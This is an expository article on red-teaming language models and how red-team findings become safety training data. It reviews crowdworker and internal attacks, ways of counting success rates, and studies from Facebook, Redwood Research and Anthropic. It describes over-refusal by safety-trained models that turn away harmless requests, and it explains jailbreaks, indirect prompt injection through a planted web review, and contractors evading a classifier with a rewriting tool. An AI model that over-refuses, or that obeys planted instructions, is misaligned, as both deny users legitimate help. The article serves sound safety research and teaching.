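# Crowdsourced and internal red-teaming as sources of safety training data for language models

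## What red teams produce and how it becomes training data

Red-teaming a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, means deliberately attacking it to find harmful or unsafe behaviour before other people do. Users can type anything, so developers cannot check every answer in advance. They ask people, who may be thousands of strangers or a few employees, to try to make the model misbehave. The findings show where the model fails and can also become safety training data, meaning examples used to make the model, or a filter around it, safer. Companies and research groups have been producing evidence since 2019 on whether outsiders or employees supply better data for that purpose.

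The term "red team" comes from the military. By the 1960s the US armed forces had red teams that modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, while a blue team represented the United States. Computer security later borrowed the idea. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods" that looks for flaws and vulnerabilities.

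That definition is broad. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises, most of them by AI companies, and 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming was for, which version of a model to attack, who should attack it or what should happen to the results. In all six exercises the attackers found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but the reviewers objected that companies and officials treated the "red-teaming" label as an assurance in itself, which they thought came close to "security theater". The term's meaning still varies between workplaces. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described simulated attacks that look for technical faults, while a risk manager described something closer to content moderation done early. One team of four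 gave each member a set of keywords to watch. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, an international specification in preparation since April 2025, is to include common definitions.

### Who does the attacking

Crowdsourced red-teaming draws on four groups of people. Crowdworkers take paid tasks through an online platform. Volunteers take part for other reasons, such as a public event or a wish to see the model handle their own language properly. Prize competitors earn money only when an attack works. Ordinary users never signed up to test anything, but some of them attack chatbots anyway, and researchers can search their chats for examples. Invited experts are outside specialists, such as virologists or election researchers, whom the developer picks and briefs. Internal red teams are made up of the developer's own employees.

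Other writers classify red teams differently. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, distinguish only internal from external teams, so a hand-picked scientist and someone working for a bounty both count as external. Feffer and colleagues distinguish chosen experts, crowds, and language models that attack other language models. Their expert group includes people both inside and outside the company.

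Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) lists seven methods that the company had tried on its own models:

- outside specialists test the model against the usage policy, for example on child safety or elections
- specialists probe for national security risks, chiefly weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI
- testers work in other languages and cultures, as in a Singapore project in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay
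- a language model writes the attacks
- testers attack with images as well as text
- crowdworkers look for harms in general
- members of the public attack models at community events, such as a 2023 challenge with thousands of participants

The list mixes who attacks with what they attack, so one Malay-speaking volunteer with a photograph could fall under three entries.

### One finding, from attack to retest

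In an invented example, a bookshop runs a chatbot whose one rule is never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A tester tells the chatbot that she finished the book last week and asks it to correct her notes for a reading group, and the chatbot names the murderer in its reply.

Her attempt is one attack, however many messages it took. It is also a jailbreak, because it got the model to do what a safeguard should prevent. A prompt injection works differently. Suppose the shop also has an AI agent, a program that browses the web on a customer's behalf, and someone has planted an instruction in an online book review telling any such agent to reveal the ending. The hostile text came from the page, and the customer asked for nothing improper. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted text with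 a developer's instructions.

The tester then writes up what happened. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI typically asks for the prompt, the answer, the category of harm, a severity rating and notes on how the tester reached that rating. A judge, which can be a person, a program or a model, then decides whether the attack succeeded. In the bookshop example the answer isn't obvious, since a customer who has read the book loses nothing by hearing the ending. Ahmad and colleagues describe this sorting as a key challenge after every campaign. Staff must work out whether an existing policy covers an example and, if none does, write a new policy or change what they want from the model. Debatable cases are common. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition or seriousness people may disagree about, such as hate speech.

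If the judge rules that it was a spoiler, the training team still needs an example of what the model should have done. So somebody writes a better answer, perhaps discussing the clues without naming the culprit, or ranks two possible answers, or labels the message as a spoiler request. A language model can then generate many variations of one finding. Anthropic describes producing hundreds or thousands of variations on its experts' prompts, and OpenAI used testers' prompts in the same way for its image generator DALL-E 3. In both accounts, the variations went into automated tests. Testing competes with training for the same prompts, because a prompt that has already been used to train a model is a poor test of it.

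After training, developers test the model again. This test is more informative with new attacks, preferably from people who have not seen the training examples. Repeating the original attack proves little, because the model may have learned only that wording.

A red team's finding can be lost at any stage before it becomes training data. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that Microsoft's red team identifies risks but leaves the fixes to product teams. Feffer and colleagues often could not tell from public documents whether a company had dealt with what its testers found.

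### Three ways to train on a finding

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on pairs of an attack and a good answer. If x is the attack and y the good answer, training adjusts the model to reduce −log p(y | x), where p is the probability the model gives to y after reading x. This penalty is large when p is small and approaches zero as p approaches 1. For example, *AutoRed* (2025) paired 2,000 machine-written attacks with refusals and used them to fine-tune Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. It reported a marked improvement on test attacks in a similar style and attributed the improvement to that similarity, which suggests that training a model to handle other styles requires fresh attacks.

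Another route is to show testers or crowdworkers two answers to the same attack and have them pick the better one. A preference model then learns to score answers in a way that predicts those picks. In the usual formulation, if answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The main model then writes new answers, receives their scores as rewards and shifts towards the kind that score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as using people's evaluations or preferences as a reward signal. An advantage over fine-tuning is that people only have to recognise the better of two answers, not write the ideal one, but the method also passes on their errors and inconsistencies. Developers can also drop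 the human choices. In *ReSI* (2026), the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and each answer earns one point or none according to an automatic safety score.

Instead of changing the chatbot, a developer can train a safety classifier, a separate model that blocks harmful requests or answers. For this purpose, the label on each example matters more than a better answer. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) gathered queries from six red-teaming datasets, removed near-duplicates and used a language model to label the rest. In most cases, the paper kept a label only if at least one of two existing classifiers agreed with it. This method is cheap, but an attack that all the older models misclassify may be mislabeled in the new training set or left out of it.

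All these methods can cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If every training example that mentions a murderer ends in a refusal, the simplest rule for the model to learn is to refuse whenever a murderer comes up, and the bookshop's chatbot will turn away a customer who wants advice on plotting her own detective story. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier research in which safety-trained models would not explain how to buy a can of Coke. The remedy is to add harmless prompts that look like attacks, together with helpful answers. *STAR-S* (2026) keeps a training example only if the model refused a harmful request or complied with a harmless one, and in *ReSI* an answer to a harmless prompt must comply in full to earn its point.

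Because attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can block more innocent messages than attacks. Suppose one message in a thousand asks for a spoiler, and the classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. Out of a million messages, it blocks 950 spoiler requests and 9,990 innocent questions. Careless labels make this worse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-read ten supposedly harmful prompts about politics from a published test set. They judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly fine to answer. Pairing all ten with refusals in training data would teach a model to over-refuse.

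### What a success rate counts

Red-teaming exercises are usually summarized by the attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts, but it can be hard to decide what to count. Suppose ten testers make 200 attempts to extract the endings of eight novels. They submit the 15 conversations they believe worked, and the judge accepts 12. No other attempt succeeded. The accepted attacks came from seven of the testers and revealed the endings of four novels. The success rate is therefore 6% if we count attempts, 80% if we count submissions, 70% if we count testers, and 50% if we count novels.

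| What the rate divides by | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| Submissions | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| People | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Novels | 4 of 8 | 50% |

Every row describes the same afternoon of testing. A company could report that 6% of attacks succeeded, a critic could reply that most testers succeeded at least once, and both would be correct.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published jailbreak figures, like the last row, usually give the share of harmful goals that attackers reached, and that the number of tries per goal varies from study to study. In one comparison they criticize, a newer jailbreaking method scored 89% and an older one 31% against the same 2023 model. The older method got one answer per request, while the newer one got 392, from which a scoring program picked the most promising. A request with a 1% chance of success on each independent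 try will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, so the two figures could not show which method was better.

The same caution applies to figures in the news. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports a prompt injection success rate of about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, that would be roughly 7% per attempt. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded declining success rates for prompt injection. This is good news to the extent that the tests behind the trend allowed the same number of attempts. Measured rates also depend on the judge. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models with the same true rate of 50% are measured at 60% and 46% because the judge makes different mistakes on each.

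Despite this, an attack can still be a useful training example, because a single successful jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, regardless of how many attempts were made. The success rate matters when someone claims that training has made the model safer or that one group of testers is better than another.

### The case for crowds and the case for insiders

The argument for crowdsourced red-teaming is that many people with different backgrounds will try attacks that a small team would not think of. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red-teaming as a complement to expert testing that widens the range of risks tested. If so, a crowd's attacks should cover more kinds of harm than a small team's for the same money, and a model trained on them should better withstand attacks from unfamiliar users. How to measure the range of harms covered is a separate problem.

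There is evidence that a large crowd of testers can add less variety than its size suggests. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to go where harmful answers came easily, leaving harder areas untouched. The short time limit may explain this more than the use of a crowd does. Feffer and colleagues noted that none of their cases had given a crowd open-ended instructions and generous resources.

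Insiders also know how the product works and can attack early versions of a model, before any safeguards are in place. They can keep a dangerous finding quiet, which matters because exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up its misuse, as Ahmad and colleagues warn. And they work for the same company as the people who train the model. An internal team will therefore probably find fewer but more serious problems, and more of its findings will reach training, sooner.

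Some of these advantages come from the company's decisions, not from using employees. A developer can give outsiders an early version of a model, as OpenAI has done with invited experts, and it can hire expertise. Because its members are on the payroll, an internal team may never recommend something as drastic as blocking a release. Red-teaming did not lead a company to hold a model back in any of the six cases that Feffer and colleagues examined. Outsiders are freer to recommend blocking a release but usually have no power to make it happen.

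A clean test of crowdsourced against internal red-teaming would train one copy of a model on a crowd's attacks and another on an equal number from an internal team, with the same people writing the good answers for both. New testers would then attack both copies, with one judge scoring the results, and a separate check would measure how often each copy refused harmless questions. Real exercises differ in testers, budget, model, judge and instructions all at once. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines how the wording of instructions can steer what testers find. A higher success rate for experts than for crowdworkers might therefore reflect greater skill, more time (six months against forty minutes) or a weaker model. The resulting datasets are also hard to compare because, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) sets out, they differ in who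 wrote the attacks, who labelled them and what counts as harm. Cost would be an obvious common measure, but companies have published little beyond crowdworkers' rates of pay, and Feffer and colleagues did not find a complete cost figure for any of their six cases.

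## Early crowdworker data for chatbots and controlled tests of its value, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tested whether training on crowdworkers' attacks helps a model more than training on ordinary examples from the same sort of crowdworkers. They tried this with filters for offensive language, with reading comprehension and with violent fiction, and the results depended heavily on what they tested the trained model against. None of these early studies compared a model trained on a crowd's attacks with one trained on an internal team's.

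### Build it, break it, fix it

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in less than a day because of its racist and sexist tweets, a warning to other chatbot makers. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook's AI research lab, wanted a safety classifier that would recognize offensive messages even when the sender was trying to evade it. Their crowdworkers attacked the classifier directly by writing offensive messages themselves, with no chatbot replying.

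The method took its name from a contest in secure programming and ran as a loop.

1. Build: the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Roughly a tenth of the comments were offensive.
2. Break: crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier marked as safe. "Offensive" meant anything not OK to send "in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online".
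3. Fix: the researchers retrained the classifier on these messages, together with harmless ones and the original comments.
4. Repeat: the workers attacked the retrained classifier.

Workers earned one point for each offensive message that got past the classifier, up to five per game. They had two tries at each point so that they could learn from a failed attempt. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. The points had no cash value, though workers could earn bonuses for good effort. Half the time, the researchers supplied a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied.

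Crowdworkers wrote 1,000 successful attacks in each of three rounds. For comparison, crowdworkers also wrote 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat, and the researchers trained a second series of classifiers on those. The last two columns of the table below give each classifier's F1 score on attacks from that round that the researchers had kept out of training. F1 combines the share of offensive messages that a classifier catches with the share of the messages it flags that are offensive. A classifier that catches 60% of offensive messages and is right about 80% of the messages it flags has an F1 of 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 69 out of 100.

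| Round | Workers' average score (out of 5) | Messages that got past | F1 after training on attacks | F1 after training on ordinary offensive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74.3% | 71.8 | 51.7 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 31.1% | 64.4 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 18.3% | 59.9 | 13.7 |

The two measures of the workers' success are consistent. If 18.3% of messages get past, a worker with two tries succeeds about 33% of the time. The expected score is then 1.7 points out of five, close to the workers' actual average of 1.6.

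Each retrained classifier was harder to beat than the last. Ordinary offensive messages were a poor substitute for attacks as training data, and tripling their number hardly helped. On third-round attacks, a classifier trained on one batch of them scored 12.3 and one trained on three batches scored 13.7. Each round's test contained only about 100 offensive messages, so small differences mean little, but the gaps between the last two columns are much larger, at 20 to 46 points.

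About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained a word from a standard list of obscenities, compared with 2.6% of first-round attacks and 1.2% of third-round attacks. Workers trying to beat a classifier used more negation, figures of speech and facts about the world. Their messages also contained less bullying and more insults against protected groups.

Training on attacks made the classifier perform worse on other text. On ordinary offensive messages, the final classifier trained on attacks scored 83.7, while the one trained on ordinary messages scored 88.0. On Wikipedia comments, the attack-trained classifier scored 78.0, down from the original's 83.3. Dinan and colleagues thought the last round had probably fitted the classifier too closely to attacks.

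### Similar attacks and new ones

All the F1 scores in the table measure robustness to similar attacks, meaning attacks from the same kind of tester, working under the same rules, as those in the training data. A developer about to release a chatbot needs robustness to new attacks, meaning ones unlike those in the training data, because the public will not follow the rules of a crowdworking task. Robustness to similar attacks is much easier to measure, since a researcher only has to hold back some of the data for testing. A classifier can become much more robust to similar attacks but only slightly more robust to new ones, for instance by learning the habits of one group of workers.

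The 2019 experiment provides some mixed evidence on new attacks. The classifier retrained on first-round attacks alone scored 32.1 on third-round attacks, compared with 12.3 for its counterpart trained on ordinary offensive messages. Some of what it had learned therefore carried over, even though the workers had since adapted to a stronger classifier.

Dinan and colleagues then showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it with something offensive. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but cruel as a reply to someone who has asked whether to hurt themselves. The workers faced the best classifier from the first three rounds, yet their average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89. That classifier processed each message without the conversation before it. The researchers collected 3,000 of these attacks and trained classifiers on them. The best one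 scored 66.4 with the conversation as input and 59.0 without it, so the new data and the design change each fixed part of the problem.

### Provoking the chatbot itself

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, had crowdworkers attack a chatbot instead of a filter. The workers held 14-message conversations with the bot and tried to provoke unsafe replies. After each reply, they marked it as safe or unsafe and, if it was unsafe, guessed how many people would object: almost nobody, fewer than 10%, fewer than half, or more than half. Three other workers then checked the labels.

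The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those. The workers attacked ten different bots, some of which already had a safety classifier. When a worker wrote something offensive, the bot's reply was also offensive about a third of the time. The bots gave unsafe replies to 12.9% of harmless-looking messages, including probing questions.

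The researchers trained a new safety classifier on the conversations, the Wikipedia comments and the 2019 data. They attached it to BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. The classifier checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If it flagged either, the bot proposed a new topic, chosen at random from 1,087 that the researchers considered safe.

They also tried to do without a separate classifier. In BlenderBot's training conversations, they replaced the reply with a change of subject wherever an existing classifier flagged a problem, then retrained the chatbot on the edited conversations. This version did not use the new attack data.

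The researchers kept 180 of the dataset's conversations out of training, and three people judged each system's replies in them. Other crowdworkers chatted normally with each bot, and these chats showed how often it changed the subject for no good reason, which is a form of over-refusal.

| Version of BlenderBot | Safe replies to attacks | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 55.0% | none |
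| With the 2019 conversation classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| With a newer classifier, not trained on attacks on bots | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| With the classifier trained on attacks on bots | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 4.8% |
| Changes of subject trained into the chatbot | 75.6% | 0.0% |

With the new classifier, trained on attack data, the bot failed in about ten of the 180 conversations, compared with 23 for the next-best classifier of the same kind. It also interrupted ordinary chats less often. People who compared its conversations with those of the unprotected bot preferred the unprotected one 53% to 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the topic filter, which steers away from subjects such as politics, religion and medical advice, prevented about four more failures but made interruptions more common again.

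The test favoured the new classifier, however, because none of the attacks were designed for it. Workers had written the 180 conversations while attacking six earlier bots, including the unprotected one, the one with the 87.2% classifier and the one trained to change the subject, so those three systems faced some attacks designed for them. Xu and colleagues did not report a live round of attacks on the new classifier, as workers had carried out on each retrained classifier in 2019, so 94.4% measures robustness to similar attacks. The bot still failed on some simple questions. When a user asked for its least favourite country, it replied that it lived in the US and hated it there.

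The labels are also limited because all the labellers lived in the United States. When they sorted messages by type of offence in a follow-up task, their agreement on whether a message was offensive at all was 0.53, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues warned that a test built on agreement between several people may miss what offends a minority.

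They also found that workers improved from one conversation to the next, and that within a conversation they did better in the later messages, presumably because they had found that bot's weak points. The workers who went on to accept more tasks had also been better than average in their first. In a crowd of this kind, the more skilled workers stay on, and this minority ends up supplying much of the useful data. These findings support giving crowdworkers longer sessions than were common in later exercises.

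### Random assignment in question answering

A model trained on attacks has an obvious advantage when the test also consists of attacks. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) examined whether this advantage extends to other kinds of tests. Their task was unrelated to safety. Workers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and marked the answers in the text.

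The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. One group tried to write questions that BERT would get wrong, the second did the same against a model called ELECTRA, and the third simply wrote questions. Every worker received $0.75 per set of five questions, and each question that beat the model earned another $0.15, so a worker could double the pay. Over seven months, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions at a cost of about $50,000. Because assignment was random, any systematic difference between the sets of questions comes from the opposing model and the bonus rather than from differences among the workers.

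Training on adversarial questions usually improved results on adversarial tests that other researchers had built earlier. On three such tests, RoBERTa, a third model, gave the exact answer 6 to 9 percentage points more often after training on questions that BERT had answered incorrectly than after training on ordinary ones.

The team then tested the models on 12 datasets from other sources, including biomedical questions, news stories and school textbooks. On nine of the 12, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones, which it had previously got wrong. On the biomedical set, it answered 35.1% exactly right after the ordinary training and 23.5% after the adversarial training. RoBERTa, however, gained about seven points on DROP, an arithmetic-heavy dataset, from one of the adversarial training sets. This exception fits the pattern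 because DROP was also written by workers trying to beat a model.

Kaushik and colleagues also compared two training sets drawn from questions that workers had written to try to beat BERT. One contained only the questions that succeeded, and the other was a random sample of everything the same workers had written about the same passages, including failures. The random sample was usually the better training set. On SQuAD, a widely used reading test, BERT scored 42.6% after training on the successful questions, 51.9% after training on the random sample and 56.4% after training on ordinary questions. A red team that keeps only its successful jailbreaks may likewise end up with a worse training set, though the study did not test this with safety data.

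The bonus probably explains part of the result, because it paid workers to find a weakness and keep exploiting it. Workers facing BERT wrote fewer questions about people and dates, which BERT seems to have handled well. Numerical reasoning was needed for 18 of 100 sampled questions from the random draw, compared with seven of 100 ordinary ones. Workers facing ELECTRA did not shift toward numerical questions. Some questions may also have beaten the model because they were badly written. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, although the researchers discarded all the work of anyone who failed too many checks.

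When the team added the adversarial questions to the 23,100 ordinary ones that the models had originally trained on, the disadvantage disappeared on several of the outside datasets.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues had run only one round, so their workers never had to abandon a trick that had stopped working. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). They made this affordable by limiting the task to ten paragraphs from old books. Workers wrote sentences about a paragraph, and the model had to decide whether each sentence definitely followed from it. One worker fooled the model by writing that Michael Faraday had at least nine uncles and/or aunts, which did follow from the paragraph.

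Workers were again split into three groups, and nobody could work in more than one. The first group wrote with no model to beat, the second wrote against a model that never changed, and the third wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round, roughly once a day. Each group produced 11,000 sentences. Other workers checked every sentence and kept between 6,900 and 7,700 per group.

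For the main test, experts wrote about 1,000 further sentences on the same ten paragraphs without using a model. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds and then levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the changing opponent scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. Individual crowdworkers averaged 93.2%. An adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues judged adversarial data better value because ordinary data had stopped helping.

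The attacks were also useful for training ALBERT, a newer model that nobody had attacked. It scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary sentences, 84.6% with those written against the fixed opponent and 85.8% with those written against the changing one. The gain was smaller, but it matters for developers, who replace their models often and would like to keep the data.

The adversarial sentences were more varied and more complex, and they contained fewer clues to the label. A model given only the sentence, without the paragraph, predicted the right label 75.4% of the time in the ordinary data but only 69.7% of the time in the data written against the changing opponent. Only the workers facing that opponent wrote increasingly complex sentences from round to round.

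The new data did not noticeably improve scores on two existing tests that used other texts. The models from all three groups scored about the same as each other and as the starting model, which had not been trained on the new data.

### Why the two studies differ

Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of rounds. In their own first four rounds, ordinary data worked better, resembling Kaushik's result. A few attacks give a model only scattered examples of odd, difficult cases, but as more are collected and old tricks stop working, the attacks come to cover most of what the task requires.

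Retraining cannot be the whole explanation. One of Wallace's groups wrote against a model that never changed, much as Kaushik's workers did, and produced a training set of the same order of magnitude. Their data still beat ordinary data on the experts' test.

The most likely reason the results differ is how the studies tested their models. Wallace's experts wrote about the same ten paragraphs as the workers, and the final models had trained on about 700 sentences about each. Kaushik's workers covered thousands of passages, with a handful of questions on each, and the outside datasets came from different subjects and writers. Wallace's test shows whether attacks can cover a small set of texts thoroughly, while Kaushik's shows whether what a model learns from one set of texts carries over to others. Neither study found a dependable benefit of that second kind, though Kaushik's team usually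 found harm and Wallace's found no effect. The tasks may also have contributed, because picking an answer out of a text allows many kinds of mistake that a yes-or-no judgement does not, but neither study can show how much this mattered.

The value of safety data therefore depends heavily on the range of inputs a chatbot must handle. The invented bookshop chatbot, with its single rule about endings, is closer to Wallace's ten paragraphs, while a general chatbot that must handle anything the public types is closer to Kaushik's 12 datasets.

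### Redwood Research's search for a filter that never fails

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, wanted a filter that would almost never let a certain kind of text through, a harder goal than good average performance. The work was practice for systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used fiction as a harmless stand-in. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a safety classifier had to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt.

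The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and was first trained on about 166,000 labelled examples from fan fiction. Contractors, hired mainly through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Surge, then looked for descriptions of injuries that it missed. The researchers trained it on three kinds of attack in turn: 1,492 examples that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 that GPT-3 produced by paraphrasing the handwritten ones, and 4,904 that contractors produced with a rewriting tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's output and suggested replacements. More than 100 people labelled data for the project, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels.

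Redwood measured success by how long a contractor took to find a failure, which avoids some of the problems with success rates because it measures effort directly. Without the tool, contractors needed 20 minutes on average before adversarial training and 44 minutes after it. With the tool, they needed 13 minutes before and 26 after. Training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed, but using the tool offset most of that increase.

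Training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 fresh continuations, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Failures this rare are hard to study by random sampling, since even 100,000 labelled examples were too few to distinguish the best classifier from the worst.

The failure rate was this low because the classifier was extremely cautious. It blocked any continuation to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury, and so rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. Readers did not notice, because the story model wrote another sentence instead. A filter on users' requests cannot do the same, because it cannot replace a person's question with a safer one.

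Four months after publication, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* was much more negative. The project "fell well short of that target", and one of the researchers needed only about 40 minutes with the tool to produce a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier assigned that continuation a 0.10% chance of injury. Redwood Research also added a note to its original announcement calling the tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results".

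The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' attacks and becoming wary of those. This is robustness to similar attacks with little or no robustness to new ones, and doubling the contractors' time could not reveal the difference, because the same contractors with the same tool supplied both the training attacks and the test. Redwood Research named several causes that it could have avoided:

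- The instructions rewarded contractors for driving the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. They wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had died earlier, and the classifier never trained on the worst failures.
- The researchers updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so many contractors found a simple trick and repeated it.
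- The classifier was too small to learn much from about 6,000 human-written attacks. Under an ordinary 50% cutoff, it still called more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks harmless.

Wallace's results support the second point, since an opponent that changed after every round yielded better data than one that stayed the same.

Of the projects in these years, this one also came closest to comparing a crowd with insiders. Members of the research team produced more blatant failures with the rewriting tool than the contractors did, which Ziegler and colleagues attributed partly to a different approach to the search. This is weak evidence that insiders are better at finding failures, because the researchers knew the classifier well and wanted blatant failures, while the contractors' instructions led them towards subtle ones. With different instructions, the contractors might have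 done as well.

### From reading tests and insults to current chatbots

Three of the five experiments concern safety. Dinan's and Xu's deal with offensive language, and Redwood's uses fictional injuries as a stand-in for real catastrophes. Kaushik's and Wallace's contain no harmful requests and are relevant to safety only by analogy.

The analogy is imperfect because few people who use a question-answering system are trying to make it fail, so a loss on ordinary questions is serious. A safety classifier faces attackers who choose what to send, and its developer may accept slightly worse results on everyday text in return for better results against them. The safety studies suggest that the loss on everyday text can be small. On the three older tests of offensive language, Xu's attack-trained classifier scored 1.5 to 2 points below one of the same size that had not trained on attacks on bots.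 Kaushik's findings are a stronger warning against training on attacks alone, or taking a good result on one team's attacks as a sign of general safety.

These figures are a poor guide to chatbots in 2026. BlenderBot often agreed with whatever a user had just typed, and the classifiers missed injuries that any current model would recognize. Ziegler and colleagues attributed many of their classifier's failures to limited ability and expected a larger model to do substantially better. The harms have also changed. Crowdworkers could serve as both attackers and judges when the harm was an insult, which almost anybody can recognize, but they cannot tell whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. Anthropic's collection of 38,961 crowdworker attacks in 2022 already involved much larger chatbots and a wider range of harms.

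The gap between similar and new attacks is more likely to have lasted, because it comes from how the data is collected, not from the size of the model. *AutoRed* (2025) fits this pattern, with a gain on attacks in a similar style. Ziegler and colleagues expected that larger models would leave researchers "in qualitatively the same situation", since even the best models of 2022 still misunderstood many things that people grasp easily. Stronger models misunderstand less, so their failures are rarer and harder for testers to find before attackers do.

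## Anthropic's 38,961 crowdworker attacks, 2022

From November 2021 to June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States attacked chatbots that Anthropic had built. The company trained safer chatbots on some of the attacks, then had crowdworkers attack those too. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues described the project in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) and published 38,961 attacks, nearly seven times the number of conversations in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset.

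### Choosing the worse answer

Of the 324 workers, 307 came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, and 17 came from Upwork. Anthropic told them to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested a few topics, but did not define harm. It asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per attack and write a short plan before starting. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* later reused these instructions as one of its five real-life templates.

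An attack was a conversation, usually with one to four messages from the worker. After each message, the chatbot gave two answers, and the conversation continued from the one the worker picked as more harmful. Showing two answers gave workers two chances per message to get a harmful answer. Each choice also produced training data by labeling which answer was more harmful. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

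Anthropic randomly assigned workers to four types of chatbot, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), without telling them which one they were attacking.

| Type of chatbot | Safety measure | Attacks, all sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None. One sample conversation shows the format | 5,152 |
| Prompted | 14 sample conversations show a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 |
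| Rejection sampling | The prompted chatbot writes 16 answers, and a preference model picks the two least harmful | 3,981 |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to write answers that the preference model scores highly | 7,871 |

The largest prompted chatbot received 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks, because the workers' choices in those conversations trained the preference model. The rejection-sampling and RLHF chatbots therefore depended on the crowd's data, unlike the plain and prompted ones.

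### From the workers' choices to a safer chatbot

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains that workers had picked the more harmful answer in each pair, so the preference model learned to score the other one higher.

Anthropic also collected a second set of comparisons, in which workers asked for ordinary help and picked the better answer. The preference model needed both sets because a chatbot can be harmless by refusing to do anything. A preference model trained on only one set did worse than chance at predicting workers' choices in the other. This makes sense, since the answer that does what the user asked tends to win in the helpfulness set and lose in the harmlessness set. The conflict affected larger models less. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness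 fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

For reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer was its preference score minus 0.001 × D, where D measures how far the chatbot had drifted from its original way of answering. Bai and colleagues thought this penalty was so small that it might be unnecessary. Training used 137,000 prompts from the collected conversations and another 369,000 that a language model wrote to imitate good human prompts.

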